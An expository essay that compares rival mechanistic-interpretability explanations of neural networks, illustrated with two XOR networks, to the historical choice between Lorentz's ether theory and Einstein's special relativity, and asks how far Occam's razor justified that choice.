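# Can Occam's razor choose between explanations of a neural network that fit its behaviour equally well? The Lorentz–Einstein comparison

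## What does it mean for two explanations of a network to fit its behaviour equally well?

Occam's razor is the rule that one should prefer the simpler of two accounts that predict equally well. Its usual illustration comes from physics. Around 1900, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz held that rulers shrink and clocks slow down when they move through the ether, a medium then thought to carry light. Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, has the same equations and predicts the same measurements, but has no ether. Physicists adopted Einstein's theory, and people often credit the razor for that choice.

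People who study artificial neural networks face a similar choice. They can give several explanations of how a network works inside, each matching all of its outputs. If simplicity was a good reason to choose Einstein's theory, it may seem like a good reason to choose the simplest explanation of a network. How far that reasoning holds depends a good deal on what counts as a match, which is less obvious for networks than for physical theories.

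### Networks and mechanistic accounts

A neural network consists of many small computing units. In the textbook description that Jurafsky and Martin (2024) give in *Speech and Language Processing*, a unit takes several numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, and adds a constant called the bias:

z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

The unit then applies a fixed non-linear function to z. The result is the unit's activation for that input. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units form layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers.

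In practice, a training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones on a set of examples. The result is a list of numbers, with no description of how they produce those outputs.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply the description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a family of methods that give short explanations of what a network does in terms of what it represents and computes inside. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) says that a satisfactory explanation of this kind has two parts. The "what" is an algorithm that approximates the network's behaviour and tracks its internal computation, and the "where" is the place in the network that carries the algorithm out. In the paper's example of a vision network that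 recognises rectangles, some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part checks that there are four right angles. A mechanistic account, or explanation for short, states which steps a network carries out inside and where.

The "where" is usually a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. Méloux and colleagues formally define a circuit by treating the network as a graph, with units as nodes and connections as edges. A circuit is then any subgraph with at least one path from input to output. Many researchers look for the circuit first and interpret its parts afterwards. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats these steps as two distinct phases of the field's work. Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for a place where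 it might run.

Every network has at least one explanation that fits: the complete record of every multiplication and addition from input to output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this the straightforward explanation. They consider it valid and accurate but not good, because it is as long as the network itself and so compresses nothing. The field's aim therefore already includes simplicity before any two explanations are compared. Using simplicity to choose among short explanations that all fit is a further step that needs its own justification.

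### Fit is relative to a set of inputs

Two networks, circuits or algorithms are behaviourally equivalent on a set of inputs X if they give the same output for every input in X. The two can be of different kinds, such as a network and one of its circuits, or a network and an algorithm on paper. An explanation fits a network's behaviour on X if the algorithm it proposes is behaviourally equivalent to the network on X. Two explanations fit equally well, in the strict sense, if both meet this condition.

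Researchers often measure partial agreement as well. Méloux and colleagues measure circuit error as the fraction of inputs in X on which the circuit and the full network disagree, so an error of zero means the two are behaviourally equivalent on X. The same measure can be applied to any proposed algorithm.

The set X matters because two explanations that are equivalent on a large set are also equivalent on every part of it, but equivalence on a part does not guarantee equivalence on the whole. X can contain every possible case for a network with two binary inputs, but not for a language model, because there is no limit to the texts someone might type. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, for instance, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 2,048 pairs of prompts to study how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, predicts which of two names should complete a sentence. This is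 a large sample of one narrow task, but an explanation that fits it perfectly may not fit other tasks, or oddly worded versions of the same one.

### Two networks that compute XOR

The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has a place in the history of the subject because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest type cannot compute it. Two layers of units can, and in more than one way. Here are two networks, each with two hidden units:

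Network A: y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Network B: y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Network A uses the weights of an example in Jurafsky and Martin, who adapt it from an earlier textbook. Unlike A's, their output unit applies ReLU again, but this makes no difference for inputs between 0 and 1, where A's output is never negative. Network B computes the absolute difference between its two inputs. The table gives both networks' outputs on the four Boolean inputs and one non-Boolean input.

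| x₁ | x₂ | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The networks are behaviourally equivalent on the first four rows, where both compute XOR, but their outputs differ completely on the fifth. As an explanation of network A, B's formula would have an error of zero on the Boolean inputs and one fifth across all five.

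The formulas also translate into different sentences. In A, the first term is positive when at least one input is on, and the second takes effect only when both are, so A naturally reads as "at least one but not both". In B, each term responds to one input exceeding the other, so B reads as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Logicians regard these as two ways of writing the same function, and O'Reilly's *Appendix A. Exercise Solutions* lists both among the possible answers to a single exercise about building an XOR network. But they are different claims about what happens inside a particular network, because the intermediate steps differ.

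Each pair (x₁, x₂) of inputs between 0 and 1 is a point in a square whose corners are the four Boolean inputs. A and B agree on the border of this square and disagree everywhere inside it, most of all at the centre, (0.5, 0.5). When x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, A gives x₁ + x₂ and B gives the larger input minus the smaller, so A exceeds B by twice the smaller input. When x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, A gives 2 − x₁ − x₂ and B still gives the larger input minus the smaller, so A exceeds B by twice the gap between the larger input and 1. In both cases the difference is twice the distance from the point to the nearest edge of the square.

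Small departures from 0 and 1 therefore produce small disagreements. At (0.05, 0.95), A gives 1 and B gives 0.9. These outputs match if rounded to the nearest whole number, but the raw numbers differ. A claim of equal fit therefore needs to specify which inputs to consider and when two outputs count as the same. Neither has a single correct choice. If a device only ever feeds its network zeros and ones, the centre of the square arguably isn't part of the behaviour that needs explaining.

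Testing more inputs does not always help, either, because two different networks can give the same output for every input. A chain of two linear units with weights 2 and 3 turns x into 6x, and so does a chain with weights 1 and 6, but the value passed between the units is 2x in the first chain and x in the second. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) studies this in larger linear networks, where the weights can drift continuously and change the hidden activations while the output stays exactly the same.

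### Two networks, or two accounts of one

The XOR example can represent two situations that are easy to confuse. In the first, we have both networks and know which formula each one implements. "At least one but not both" describes A, and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" describes B. Both descriptions are true, so we don't have to choose between them. If one formula were simpler by some measure, that would be no reason to think that both networks implement it.

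Now suppose a sealed box contains one network, accepts only zeros and ones, and computes XOR. One person says the network is A, and another says it is B. At most one of them is right, and possibly neither is. The outputs cannot show which network is inside, because A and B can both be built and both give the same outputs. Someone might therefore appeal to Occam's razor to choose between the two explanations.

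Trained networks that behave similarly can differ internally. A study by He and colleagues compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. In one run, a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) was enough to carry the answer to a task, while in another the smallest sufficient set had five heads. The two runs scored 99% and 97% on the task, so their behaviour was close but not strictly equivalent. The same paper also describes an exact case, in which a network with feedback loops and a simple forward chain have identical output probabilities when their outputs are read at a fixed delay after the input.

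Researchers have also found conflicting explanations of the same network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start with two studies of the same algorithmic task that seemed to give valid explanations of the same model, but with contradictory mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues trained a very small network on XOR and found many conflicting explanations that all passed the field's usual tests.

Two explanations can differ without conflicting. For example, one might describe a network as a logical formula and another as arithmetic on activations, and both may be correct at their own level of detail. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. We have to ask which explanation to prefer only when they are incompatible in this sense.

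### The question from physics

The sealed box is the situation that resembles Lorentz and Einstein, because it has two accounts of one world. In the Physics FAQ's entry on Occam's razor, Gibbs (1996) calls the Lorentz–Einstein comparison "the canonical example" of the razor at work in physics. He recommends that scientists prefer the simpler of competing theories only when the theories make exactly the same predictions. He warns against stronger versions of the razor, such as the maxim that the simplest explanation is most likely to be accurate. These extend it to theories that make different predictions. He argues that scientists should test those predictions, and use simplicity as at most a rule of thumb until someone can do the experiment.

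By that standard, whether the narrow razor applies depends largely on which inputs the box accepts. If it accepts fractions, a single run at (0.5, 0.5) decides between A and B, and choosing the simpler one without that run would be the misuse that Gibbs describes. If it accepts only zeros and ones, or if it contains one of the two linear chains, the rival accounts agree on every output anyone could observe, and the razor seems to apply. They still differ about the hidden activations, which researchers can often read. The question is then whether the reasons for preferring Einstein's theory to Lorentz's, whatever they were, are also reasons to believe the simplest mechanistic account of those that fit a network's behaviour equally well.

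In their work on interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the razor with another historical case, this one from astronomy. They compare Ptolemy's system, which has the Earth at the centre and many epicycles (small circles that ride on larger ones), with the Copernican system, which they describe as having planets in ellipses around the Sun. They write that both could fit the data and that the razor favours Copernicus. The history fits this example only loosely. Johannes Kepler introduced the ellipses decades after Copernicus, and Ptolemy's arrangement gets the phases of Venus wrong, so observation had a large part in the outcome.

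Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations of a network might have to coexist, as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics do. They describe the two forms as positing different underlying entities but yielding identical predictions. Physicists keep both and use whichever makes a given problem easier. The Lorentz–Einstein case is harder because physicists gave up Lorentz's theory even though its predictions agreed with Einstein's.

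## How did Lorentz's ether theory and special relativity come to make the same predictions?

Lorentz built his theory piece by piece over about twelve years, largely to explain why experiments kept failing to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Einstein started in 1905 from the principle that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion, which implied that no such experiment could succeed. Both men arrived at the same equations, called the Lorentz transformations, but Lorentz's version still contained a mistake and relied on an assumption about forces that he could not test directly.

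### The ether and the search for motion through it

Nineteenth-century physicists believed in the ether because they regarded light as a wave, and a wave seemed to need something to travel in. According to James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, light travels through empty space at a fixed speed, c, of about 300,000 kilometres per second. Physicists assumed this was light's speed relative to the ether.

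In *Attempt at a Theory of Electrical and Optical Phenomena in Moving Bodies* (1895), Lorentz followed the French physicist Augustin Fresnel in assuming that the ether is at rest while the Earth passes through it. By "at rest" he meant only that no part of the ether moves relative to another part, and he declined to speculate about what the ether was. Einstein joked in his lecture *Ether and Relativity* (1920) that immobility was the only mechanical property Lorentz had left the ether.

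If light moves at c through a still ether, its speed relative to the Earth should depend on its direction. The American physicist Albert Michelson looked for this effect in 1881, and again in 1887 with Edward Morley. They split a beam of light, sent the two halves back and forth along perpendicular arms of equal length L, and brought them together to form a pattern of light and dark fringes. If one arm points along the Earth's motion at speed v, the round trips should take these times:

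- along the motion: (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)
- across the motion: (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

The trip along the motion takes longer, by about Lv²/c³. Turning the apparatus through a right angle swaps the arms, which should shift the fringes. For the 1887 experiment, with a light path of 22 metres, Lorentz gives an expected shift of 0.4 times the distance between fringes. Michelson and Morley saw a shift of at most 0.02 times that distance, and Lorentz thought even this was probably observational error.

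### Contraction

George FitzGerald, in *The Ether and the Earth's Atmosphere* (1889), suggested that moving through the ether changes a body's length by an amount that depends on v²/c². Lorentz independently proposed the same thing in *The Relative Motion of the Earth and the Aether* (1892), after he had, he said, long searched for an explanation and found no other. If the arm along the motion is shorter by the fraction v²/2c², the two trips take the same time, apart from differences far too small to observe.

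At the Earth's orbital speed this fraction is one part in two hundred million, which would shorten the Earth's diameter by about 6 centimetres. A ruler laid alongside a contracted body would not show the change, because the ruler would contract too.

Lorentz had a reason to expect contraction, though he did not put much weight on it. The forces between molecules determine the shape of a solid body. If motion through the ether changes these forces as his equations implied it changes electric forces, the body settles into a shape that exactly accounts for the experiment's result. But nobody knew whether molecular forces changed this way. Other shapes also fit the result, since a body that widened across its motion would produce the same result as one that shortened along it. As Brown points out in *The origins of length contraction*, Lorentz first proposed a family of possible deformations,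 and the strictly lengthwise contraction of most later accounts was only one of them.

### Local time

Contraction dealt with an effect that depends on v²/c². Lorentz also had to explain why experiments with lenses, prisms and electric currents showed no effect that depends on v/c, which would be about ten thousand times larger. Maxwell's equations become more complicated when one rewrites them for a system that moves through the ether. In his 1895 book Lorentz found that they return almost to their original form if one replaces the time t by a new variable:

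t′ = t − vx/c²

Here x is the position along the direction of motion. Lorentz called t′ the local time, because it differs from place to place, and contrasted it with the "general time" t.

Lorentz used local time, t′, to carry solutions over from resting systems to moving ones. Suppose an arrangement of lamps and lenses, at rest in the ether, produces a certain pattern of light. The same formulas with t′ in place of t then describe a pattern the arrangement can produce when it moves. A place that is dark when the apparatus rests stays dark when it moves, so the pattern does not reveal the motion.

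This argument does not require clocks to show local time. The editorial note *Einstein on the Theory of Relativity* (Stachel et al., 1989) calls Lorentz's method "essentially a calculational tool". Even in 1904, Lorentz distinguished local time from what he called true time.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1900) gave local time a physical meaning. He imagined observers who share a common motion without knowing it, and who set their clocks by exchanging light signals, assuming that light takes equally long in both directions. If two clocks are a distance x apart along the motion, light actually takes x/(c − v) to reach the front clock and x/(c + v) to return. By splitting the round-trip time equally, the observers set the front clock behind by half the difference, vx/(c² − v²). To the accuracy Poincaré was using, that is vx/c², so their clocks show Lorentz's local time. He still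 called t the true time, and regarded the observers as mistaken about how long the signals take.

### The transformations of 1904

By 1904 there were more failed experiments to account for. Lord Rayleigh and DeWitt Brace had looked for double refraction, a splitting of light that contraction might cause in transparent bodies. Frederick Trouton and Henry Noble had looked for a twisting force on a charged condenser. Poincaré had also complained that Lorentz needed a new hypothesis for each new result. Lorentz (1904), in *Electromagnetic Phenomena in a System Moving with Any Velocity*, agreed that this was "somewhat artificial", and tried to treat all the cases together, for any speed below that of light and without leaving out small terms. In modern notation, his new variables were:

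x′ = γ(x − vt)

y′ = y, z′ = z

t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Lorentz wrote these in an equivalent form that measures x from a point moving with the system. They contain the lengthwise contraction, by a factor of 1/γ, and the old local time, now multiplied by γ. They also imply that a process inside a moving body takes γ times as long as it does at rest, so a moving clock runs slow. This slowing was easy to overlook, and Lorentz's 1904 paper does not discuss clocks. Poincaré ignored it at first and acknowledged it only in April 1909, according to *Poincaré on clocks in motion* (Walter, 2014).

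To make physical bodies follow these formulas, Lorentz assumed that electrons, which he pictured as small charged spheres, flatten in the direction of motion. He also assumed that every force between particles changes with motion as electric forces do, and that the masses of all particles change as an electron's does. He then concluded that no optical experiment with a light source on Earth could detect the Earth's motion by recording where light and darkness fall.

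### Einstein's two postulates

Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, begins with a magnet and a conductor. When the magnet moves and the conductor rests, the theory of the time describes an electric field around the magnet, which drives a current. When the conductor moves and the magnet rests, there is no such field, but a different force in the conductor drives the same current. The current depends only on the relative motion, yet the theory gives two separate accounts of it. Einstein took this, together with the failure to detect motion relative to the ether, as a sign that nothing in nature corresponds to absolute rest. He adopted two postulates:

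1. The laws of physics are the same in all systems that move steadily relative to one another.
2. Light in empty space travels at the speed c, whatever the motion of its source.

An ether theorist could accept the second postulate for a system at rest in the ether, since the speed of a wave in a medium does not depend on what produced it. Stachel and colleagues note that Wilhelm Wien and Max Abraham had already stressed the constancy of the speed of light in 1904. The two postulates together are much more surprising, because they mean everyone in steady motion measures the same speed for the same flash of light.

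Einstein reconciled them by examining what it means for distant events to happen at the same time. He defined clocks A and B as synchronised if, by their readings, light takes as long to travel from A to B as it does to return. Observers on a moving rod who apply this rule disagree with observers at rest about which clocks are synchronised, for the same reason that Poincaré's observers were wrong about true time. For Einstein, neither group is wrong, because whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the system in which one describes them.

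Einstein derived from the postulates the transformations that Lorentz had published a year earlier. Stachel and colleagues report that he knew Lorentz's 1895 book but not the later papers. Einstein then used the transformations to show that a moving sphere, measured from the resting system, is shorter along its motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). A clock moving at speed v has position x = vt, and putting this into the equation for t′ gives t′ = t√(1 − v²/c²), so the clock runs slow. If something moves at speed w inside a system that itself moves at speed v in the same direction, its combined speed is (v + w)/(1 + vw/c²), which is less than c if both v and w are, and equal to c if w = c. Einstein wrote that introducing an ether would prove "superfluous" in such a theory.

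### One measurement in both theories

A carriage that is 300 metres long at rest moves along a track at 0.6c. Travellers inside send a flash of light from the rear to the front and time it with a clock at each end. In one microsecond (µs), light travels 300 metres and the carriage travels 180 metres. At this speed, √(1 − v²/c²) is 0.8.

Suppose first that Lorentz is right and that the track is at rest in the ether. The carriage shrinks to 240 metres. Its front end moves away from the flash, so the flash gains on it by 300 − 180 = 120 metres per microsecond and takes 2.0 µs to reach it. The travellers' clocks run slow and record 1.6 µs of this. The front clock is also behind the rear one by vx/c², where x is the carriage's rest length of 300 metres, so it is 0.6 µs behind. If the rear clock reads zero when the flash leaves, the front clock therefore reads 1.0 µs when it arrives. The travellers'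 rulers have shrunk too, so they still measure the carriage as 300 metres long and calculate the speed of light as c.

On the way back the rear of the carriage moves towards the flash, but the reading is the same.

| | Rear to front | Front to rear |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the carriage | 240 m | 240 m |
| Rate at which the flash closes the gap | 120 m/µs | 480 m/µs |
| True time taken | 2.0 µs | 0.5 µs |
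| Time recorded by slowed clocks | 1.6 µs | 0.4 µs |
| Correction for the clocks' settings | −0.6 µs | +0.6 µs |
| Reading | 1.0 µs | 1.0 µs |

In Einstein's theory the travellers can treat the carriage as being at rest. It is 300 metres long and light crosses it at c, so the reading is 1.0 µs in each direction. Someone beside the track who applies Einstein's theory to the same flash gets every number in the table. Lorentz would say that the carriage is really 240 metres long, that the flash really takes 2.0 µs to reach the front, and that the travellers' figures result from distorted instruments. In Einstein's theory both sets of figures are correct, each in its own system.

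If the travellers set their clocks with light signals, assuming that light is equally fast in both directions, their measurements are guaranteed to agree with that assumption. But the round-trip time doesn't depend on how the clocks are set, because it needs only the rear clock, which records 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 µs for 600 metres. The travellers could also set both clocks at the rear and carry one forward very slowly. While it moves, the carried clock travels slightly faster through the ether than the other and so runs slightly slower. In the limit of very slow transport, it loses 0.6 µs on the way, exactly as much as the light signals would have set it back.

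The theories also agree about what the travellers measure beside the track. Einstein's first postulate implies that they should find objects there contracted, so that a 300-metre platform measures 240 metres. Lorentz's theory gives the same result, even though the platform is at rest in the ether and only the travellers' rulers have shrunk, again because of how the clocks are set. To measure the platform, the travellers mark where its two ends are when their clocks show the same time. The marks are 240 of their own metres apart, or 192 true metres. But the clock at the forward mark is behind, so they make that mark 0.6 µs later, by which time the carriage has moved another 108 metres. The marks therefore span 192 + 108 = 300 metres of platform, and the travellers record 240.

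The travellers therefore cannot find out whether the carriage or the track is at rest in the ether. Lorentz could suppose instead that the carriage is at rest, and every reading would be the same.

### How far the equivalence reaches

Lorentz's theory matches special relativity only when it includes all three of his effects. His 1892 theory had contraction but no slowing of clocks. In that theory, a round trip along the carriage and a round trip along a 300-metre arm pointing across the motion both take 2.5 µs, so Michelson's experiment, which compares two such trips, shows no difference. But a clock that did not slow would record 2.5 µs where Einstein predicts 2.0, and the figure would change with the speed of the carriage. In 1932 Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for a change of this kind, using arms of unequal length, and found none. Janssen, in *Reassessing Lorentz's theory for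 the electrodynamics of moving bodies*, credits the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum with showing that their experiment could test the contraction hypothesis. Contraction alone thus matches special relativity on one set of experiments but not on a larger one, much as the two XOR networks agree on zeros and ones but not on fractions.

Lorentz's 1904 theory came closer but contained an error. Poincaré (1906), in *On the dynamics of the electron*, found that Lorentz had used the wrong formulas for the density and velocity of electric charge in the moving system. The velocity in Lorentz's formula was not the rate at which his x′ changes with his t′. Suppose a charge moves through the ether at 0.9c, in the same direction as the carriage. Relative to the carriage, its velocity in the new variables should be (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.65c, but Lorentz's formula gives about 0.47c. The two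 velocities agree for charges at rest in the carriage and almost agree for charges moving slowly relative to it. For other charges, one of Maxwell's equations gains an extra term, so the moving system no longer corresponds exactly to a resting one. Poincaré corrected the formulas, which removed the extra term, and described his differences with Lorentz as of secondary importance.

Poincaré also showed that electromagnetic forces alone could not hold Lorentz's electron together. He added a constant external pressure to the theory, which keeps the electron from flying apart and explains why it contracts only along its direction of motion.

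Lorentz had to assume that every force, including those he knew nothing about, changes with motion as electric forces do. Maxwell's equations cover electricity, magnetism and light, but the carriage also depends on whatever holds its atoms and molecules together. If some force did not change in the same way, a rod held together by that force might stay 300 metres long while the carriage around it shrank to 240. The travellers could then work out their speed through the ether from the mismatch, and Einstein's first postulate would be false. Janssen, in *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, describes the assumption as a generalised form of the contraction hypothesis. It applies even to gravity. Poincaré worked out that gravity would then have to travel at the speed of light, and he found laws of gravity that met this condition and reduced to Newton's for slow bodies.

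The equivalence therefore holds for a completed version of Lorentz's theory, in which the formulas for charge are corrected and all forces and masses follow the Lorentz transformations. That version agrees with special relativity about every measurement. Janssen accepts Lorentz's own claim that the theories are empirically equivalent, and Acuña's *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory* (2013) refers to their "predictive equivalence". Both still argue that there are good grounds for choosing Einstein's theory. The equivalence does not extend to general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity.

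### Kaufmann's electrons

Physicists at the time could see that at least one kind of experiment would either support both theories or count against both. From 1901 the German physicist Walter Kaufmann used electric and magnetic fields to deflect the fast electrons that radium emits. The deflections depend on the electron's transverse mass, its resistance to being pushed sideways. Lorentz and Einstein both predicted that this mass grows in proportion to γ. Abraham, who treated the electron as a rigid sphere that never contracts, predicted slower growth. At 0.9c, for example, the transverse mass is about 2.3 times its value at rest according to Lorentz and Einstein, and about 1.8 times according to Abraham.

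Even such a large difference was hard to detect, because Kaufmann had to infer the electrons' speeds from the same deflections that he used to test the theories. In his 1904 paper, Lorentz reanalysed measurements that Kaufmann had interpreted as confirming Abraham's formula. He chose new values for the constants and the speeds, changing one electron's speed from Kaufmann's 0.851c to 0.794c. With these adjustments, his own formula fitted the measurements about as well as Abraham's.

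Kaufmann made more precise measurements and published the full results in 1906. They favoured Abraham's theory, and Kaufmann concluded that they were incompatible with the predictions Lorentz and Einstein shared. He counted this as evidence against a single "Lorentz–Einstein" theory, since no result could have contradicted only one of their formulas.

Other physicists questioned this verdict. Max Planck re-analysed the data and, according to Stachel and colleagues, concluded that they did not definitively refute the Lorentz–Einstein predictions. Wilhelm Röntgen reportedly thought the observations were not accurate enough to be decisive. Einstein wrote in 1907 that, given the difficulty of the experiment, one might be inclined to call the agreement satisfactory, but he acknowledged that the deviations were systematic and that only more varied observations could settle their cause.

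The physicist Alfred Bucherer (1908) wrote to Einstein that his own experiments had confirmed the "Lorentz-Einstein" theory, which surprised him because he had trusted Kaufmann's measurements when he began. Other physicists questioned his results, and experiments with cathode rays from 1910 onwards were also inconclusive. According to Stachel and colleagues, almost a decade passed before physicists had generally accepted data on how an electron's mass varies with its speed. These data supported the formula that Lorentz and Einstein shared, which counted against Abraham's theory but gave no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Lorentz's.

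## Was it Occam's razor that decided for Einstein?

Occam's razor only partly explains the choice of Einstein's theory over Lorentz's. One form of the razor counts against Lorentz's theory, but it relies on a particular fact about the laws of physics, so a general preference for simple theories would not be enough. Philosophers have also offered reasons for choosing Einstein's theory that have little to do with simplicity, and some deny that there was a choice to make. The physicists who took up relativity after 1905 had mixed motives, and many adopted it because it was useful.

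### The rest frame as surplus structure

According to the usual argument, no experiment can detect the ether's state of rest, and Einstein derives the same predictions without it, so by Occam's razor we should drop it.

Physicists believe in quarks, though nobody has ever isolated one, because a theory with different quarks would make different predictions. So being hard to observe cannot be the whole problem with the ether. Lorentz's theory has many versions, which differ only in the ether's state of rest and all make the same predictions. One puts the ether at rest relative to the railway track of the earlier example, another puts it at rest relative to the carriage, and there is one for every other steady velocity below that of light. The versions disagree about which rulers have really shrunk, but they agree about every instrument reading. A follower of Lorentz has to believe that exactly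 one version is true, and no measurement can show which. Philosophers of physics use the term "surplus structure" for a part of a theory that can be changed without changing its predictions.

The versions agree because of a symmetry, which is a change that turns any history the laws allow into another history they allow. In the completed form of Lorentz's theory, the Lorentz transformations are symmetries of every law. Suppose we use one of these transformations to give everything in the world, matter and fields together, an extra velocity through the ether. The new history still obeys the laws, and the people in it read the same numbers off the same instruments.

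The philosopher John Earman turned this kind of reasoning into the rule that the laws should have the same symmetries as space and time. Einstein's theory satisfies this rule, but in Lorentz's theory the laws have symmetries that space and time lack, because the change just described leaves the laws the same but alters how fast everything is really moving. Earman takes such a mismatch as a sign that a theory has surplus structure.

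The symmetry argument is more specific than a preference for simplicity, because it identifies one part of the theory to give up without counting entities or comparing the lengths of equations. It also depends on a fact that experiments could have contradicted. If some force had not followed the Lorentz transformations, the rest frame would have been detectable, and the theory would have needed it however much complexity it added.

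### Why deleting the rest frame is not enough

The argument works best against Newton's absolute space. Newton believed in a true state of rest, but his laws of motion and gravity involve only the accelerations of bodies and the distances between them. Adding the same velocity to every body therefore changes nothing anyone could observe. We can remove absolute rest without changing any of Newton's laws. The spacetime that remains, called Galilean spacetime, still has a single time that everyone shares.

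Bradley argues in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz* that removing the ether's state of rest from Lorentz's theory does not give us Einstein's. That change alone returns us to Galilean spacetime, where velocities simply add. A traveller moving at 0.6c would meet light from behind at 0.4c and light from ahead at 1.6c. Maxwell's equations could then hold for only one state of motion, and nothing in the theory would single out that state, so the theory would not be a workable alternative to Einstein's either.

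To reach Einstein's theory, one has to give up the shared time as well. The result is Minkowski spacetime, which Hermann Minkowski described in 1908. The time t and the distance x between two events now depend on who measures them, and only a combination of the two is the same for everyone:

s² = c²t² − x²

In the example of the carriage, the flash left the rear clock and returned 2.0 µs later by that clock. For the travellers, x is zero, because both events happened at the clock, and ct is 600 metres. For someone beside the track, the round trip took 2.5 µs, so ct is 750 metres, and the clock meanwhile moved 450 metres. Since 750² − 450² = 600², the travellers and the person beside the track agree that s is 600 metres. Lorentz would add that 2.5 µs and 450 metres are the true time and distance, whereas in Einstein's theory there is no true way of dividing s into a time and a distance.

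Bradley concludes that something undetectable is surplus only if one can remove it and still have a theory that fits the observations, which depends on its role in the theory. In Lorentz's theory, moving bodies contract and moving clocks slow down because of how they interact with the ether, and these effects are why nobody can detect it. The ether therefore has a role in explaining the observations that Newton's absolute space did not have.

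Bradley also considers a reply based on a common standard, by which one structure has more in it than another if its symmetries are only some of the other's. Lorentz's space and time then have more structure than Minkowski spacetime, and can be described as Minkowski spacetime with a preferred state of rest added. Removing that state of rest leaves Minkowski spacetime without any other change. Bradley answers that this describes the mathematics correctly but misses what the theory meant, since Lorentz thought of the ether as distorting bodies in Newtonian space and time.

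Both sides have a point. The razor can remove the rest frame only after someone has found a way to write the laws without it, and finding one was most of the achievement. Nothing guaranteed that such a formulation existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* discuss versions of Newton's theory that differ only in an absolute velocity, and likewise caution that it may not always be possible to keep what rival theories share and discard the rest. Bradley adds that philosophers have compared the structure of the two spacetimes only fairly recently, so the comparison cannot explain why physicists chose as they did.

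### Lorentz's reason for keeping the ether

Lorentz knew the rest frame was undetectable, but he believed in the ether and true simultaneity for the rest of his life. His main argument was that a field needs a carrier. A wave in water is a state of the water, and he thought an electromagnetic field must likewise be a state of something.

In *Reassessing Lorentz's theory for the electrodynamics of moving bodies*, Janssen rates this argument more highly than most historians do. Philosophers still use a version of it to argue that spacetime itself is real. A field theory assigns a field strength to every point, including points without matter, so it seems the points must exist to have one.

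Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that fields need a carrier, and a carrier need not have a state of rest. The points of Minkowski spacetime, for example, have none. Einstein accepted something close to this in his 1920 lecture, where he said that one could still believe in an ether as long as one didn't assign it a definite state of motion. Lorentz's argument may therefore be a reason to keep the ether despite Occam's razor, but it doesn't answer the symmetry argument against a rest frame.

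### Coincidence or common origin

Janssen believes he has a "knock-out argument" against Lorentz's theory, aimed at its assumption that every force changes with motion as electric forces do. In that theory, the forces that hold a crystal together and the force that holds a planet in its orbit both obey the Lorentz transformations, but for no shared reason, so Lorentz has to treat their agreement as a coincidence. For Einstein, the transformations describe space and time, so they apply to everything in them. Janssen draws on the philosopher Wesley Salmon's work on common causes: when several facts match and a single origin could explain the match, one should infer the single origin.

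This reasoning resembles the razor, but it has a different basis. A teacher who finds the same odd mistakes in two essays suspects that both came from one source. She suspects this because students working separately would be unlikely to make the same mistakes, not because one source is fewer than two. Maxwell's equations already have the Lorentz symmetry. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the other three forces known today had an even chance of sharing it. The chance that all three would share it is then one in eight, whereas Einstein's theory requires all three to share it. Lorentz's completed theory gives the right predictions only because it assumes that every force has the symmetry. That assumption covered the strong and weak nuclear forces, which were unknown in 1905, but Lorentz had no particular reason to expect that it would hold for them.

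One objection is that Einstein's theory may not supply a common origin. According to Harvey Brown and Oliver Pooley, whose view Bradley discusses, the structure of spacetime does not explain why the laws have their symmetry. On their view, the laws are more fundamental, and the geometry summarises how rulers and clocks behave under them. Bradley thinks Einstein's theory explains more either way, because its laws and its spacetime match, so one can explain the other. But if Brown and Pooley are right, it is less clear why the different forces share the same symmetry, and Janssen needs to answer that.

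A defender of Lorentz can also propose a common origin. Physicists have modelled imaginary worlds in which everything, including rulers and clocks, consists of sound waves in a fluid. A wave pattern moving through the fluid contracts and its internal processes slow down, exactly as in the Lorentz transformations but with the speed of sound in place of c. Observers inside measure the same speed of sound in every direction and cannot detect the fluid, though someone outside could see it. Everything in such a world transforms in the same way because it all consists of waves with the same speed. If matter in our world consisted of waves in an ether, that would explain both Lorentz's coincidence and the principle of relativity, which Einstein assumed as a postulate. On those grounds, one could even call Lorentz's theory the more economical of the two.

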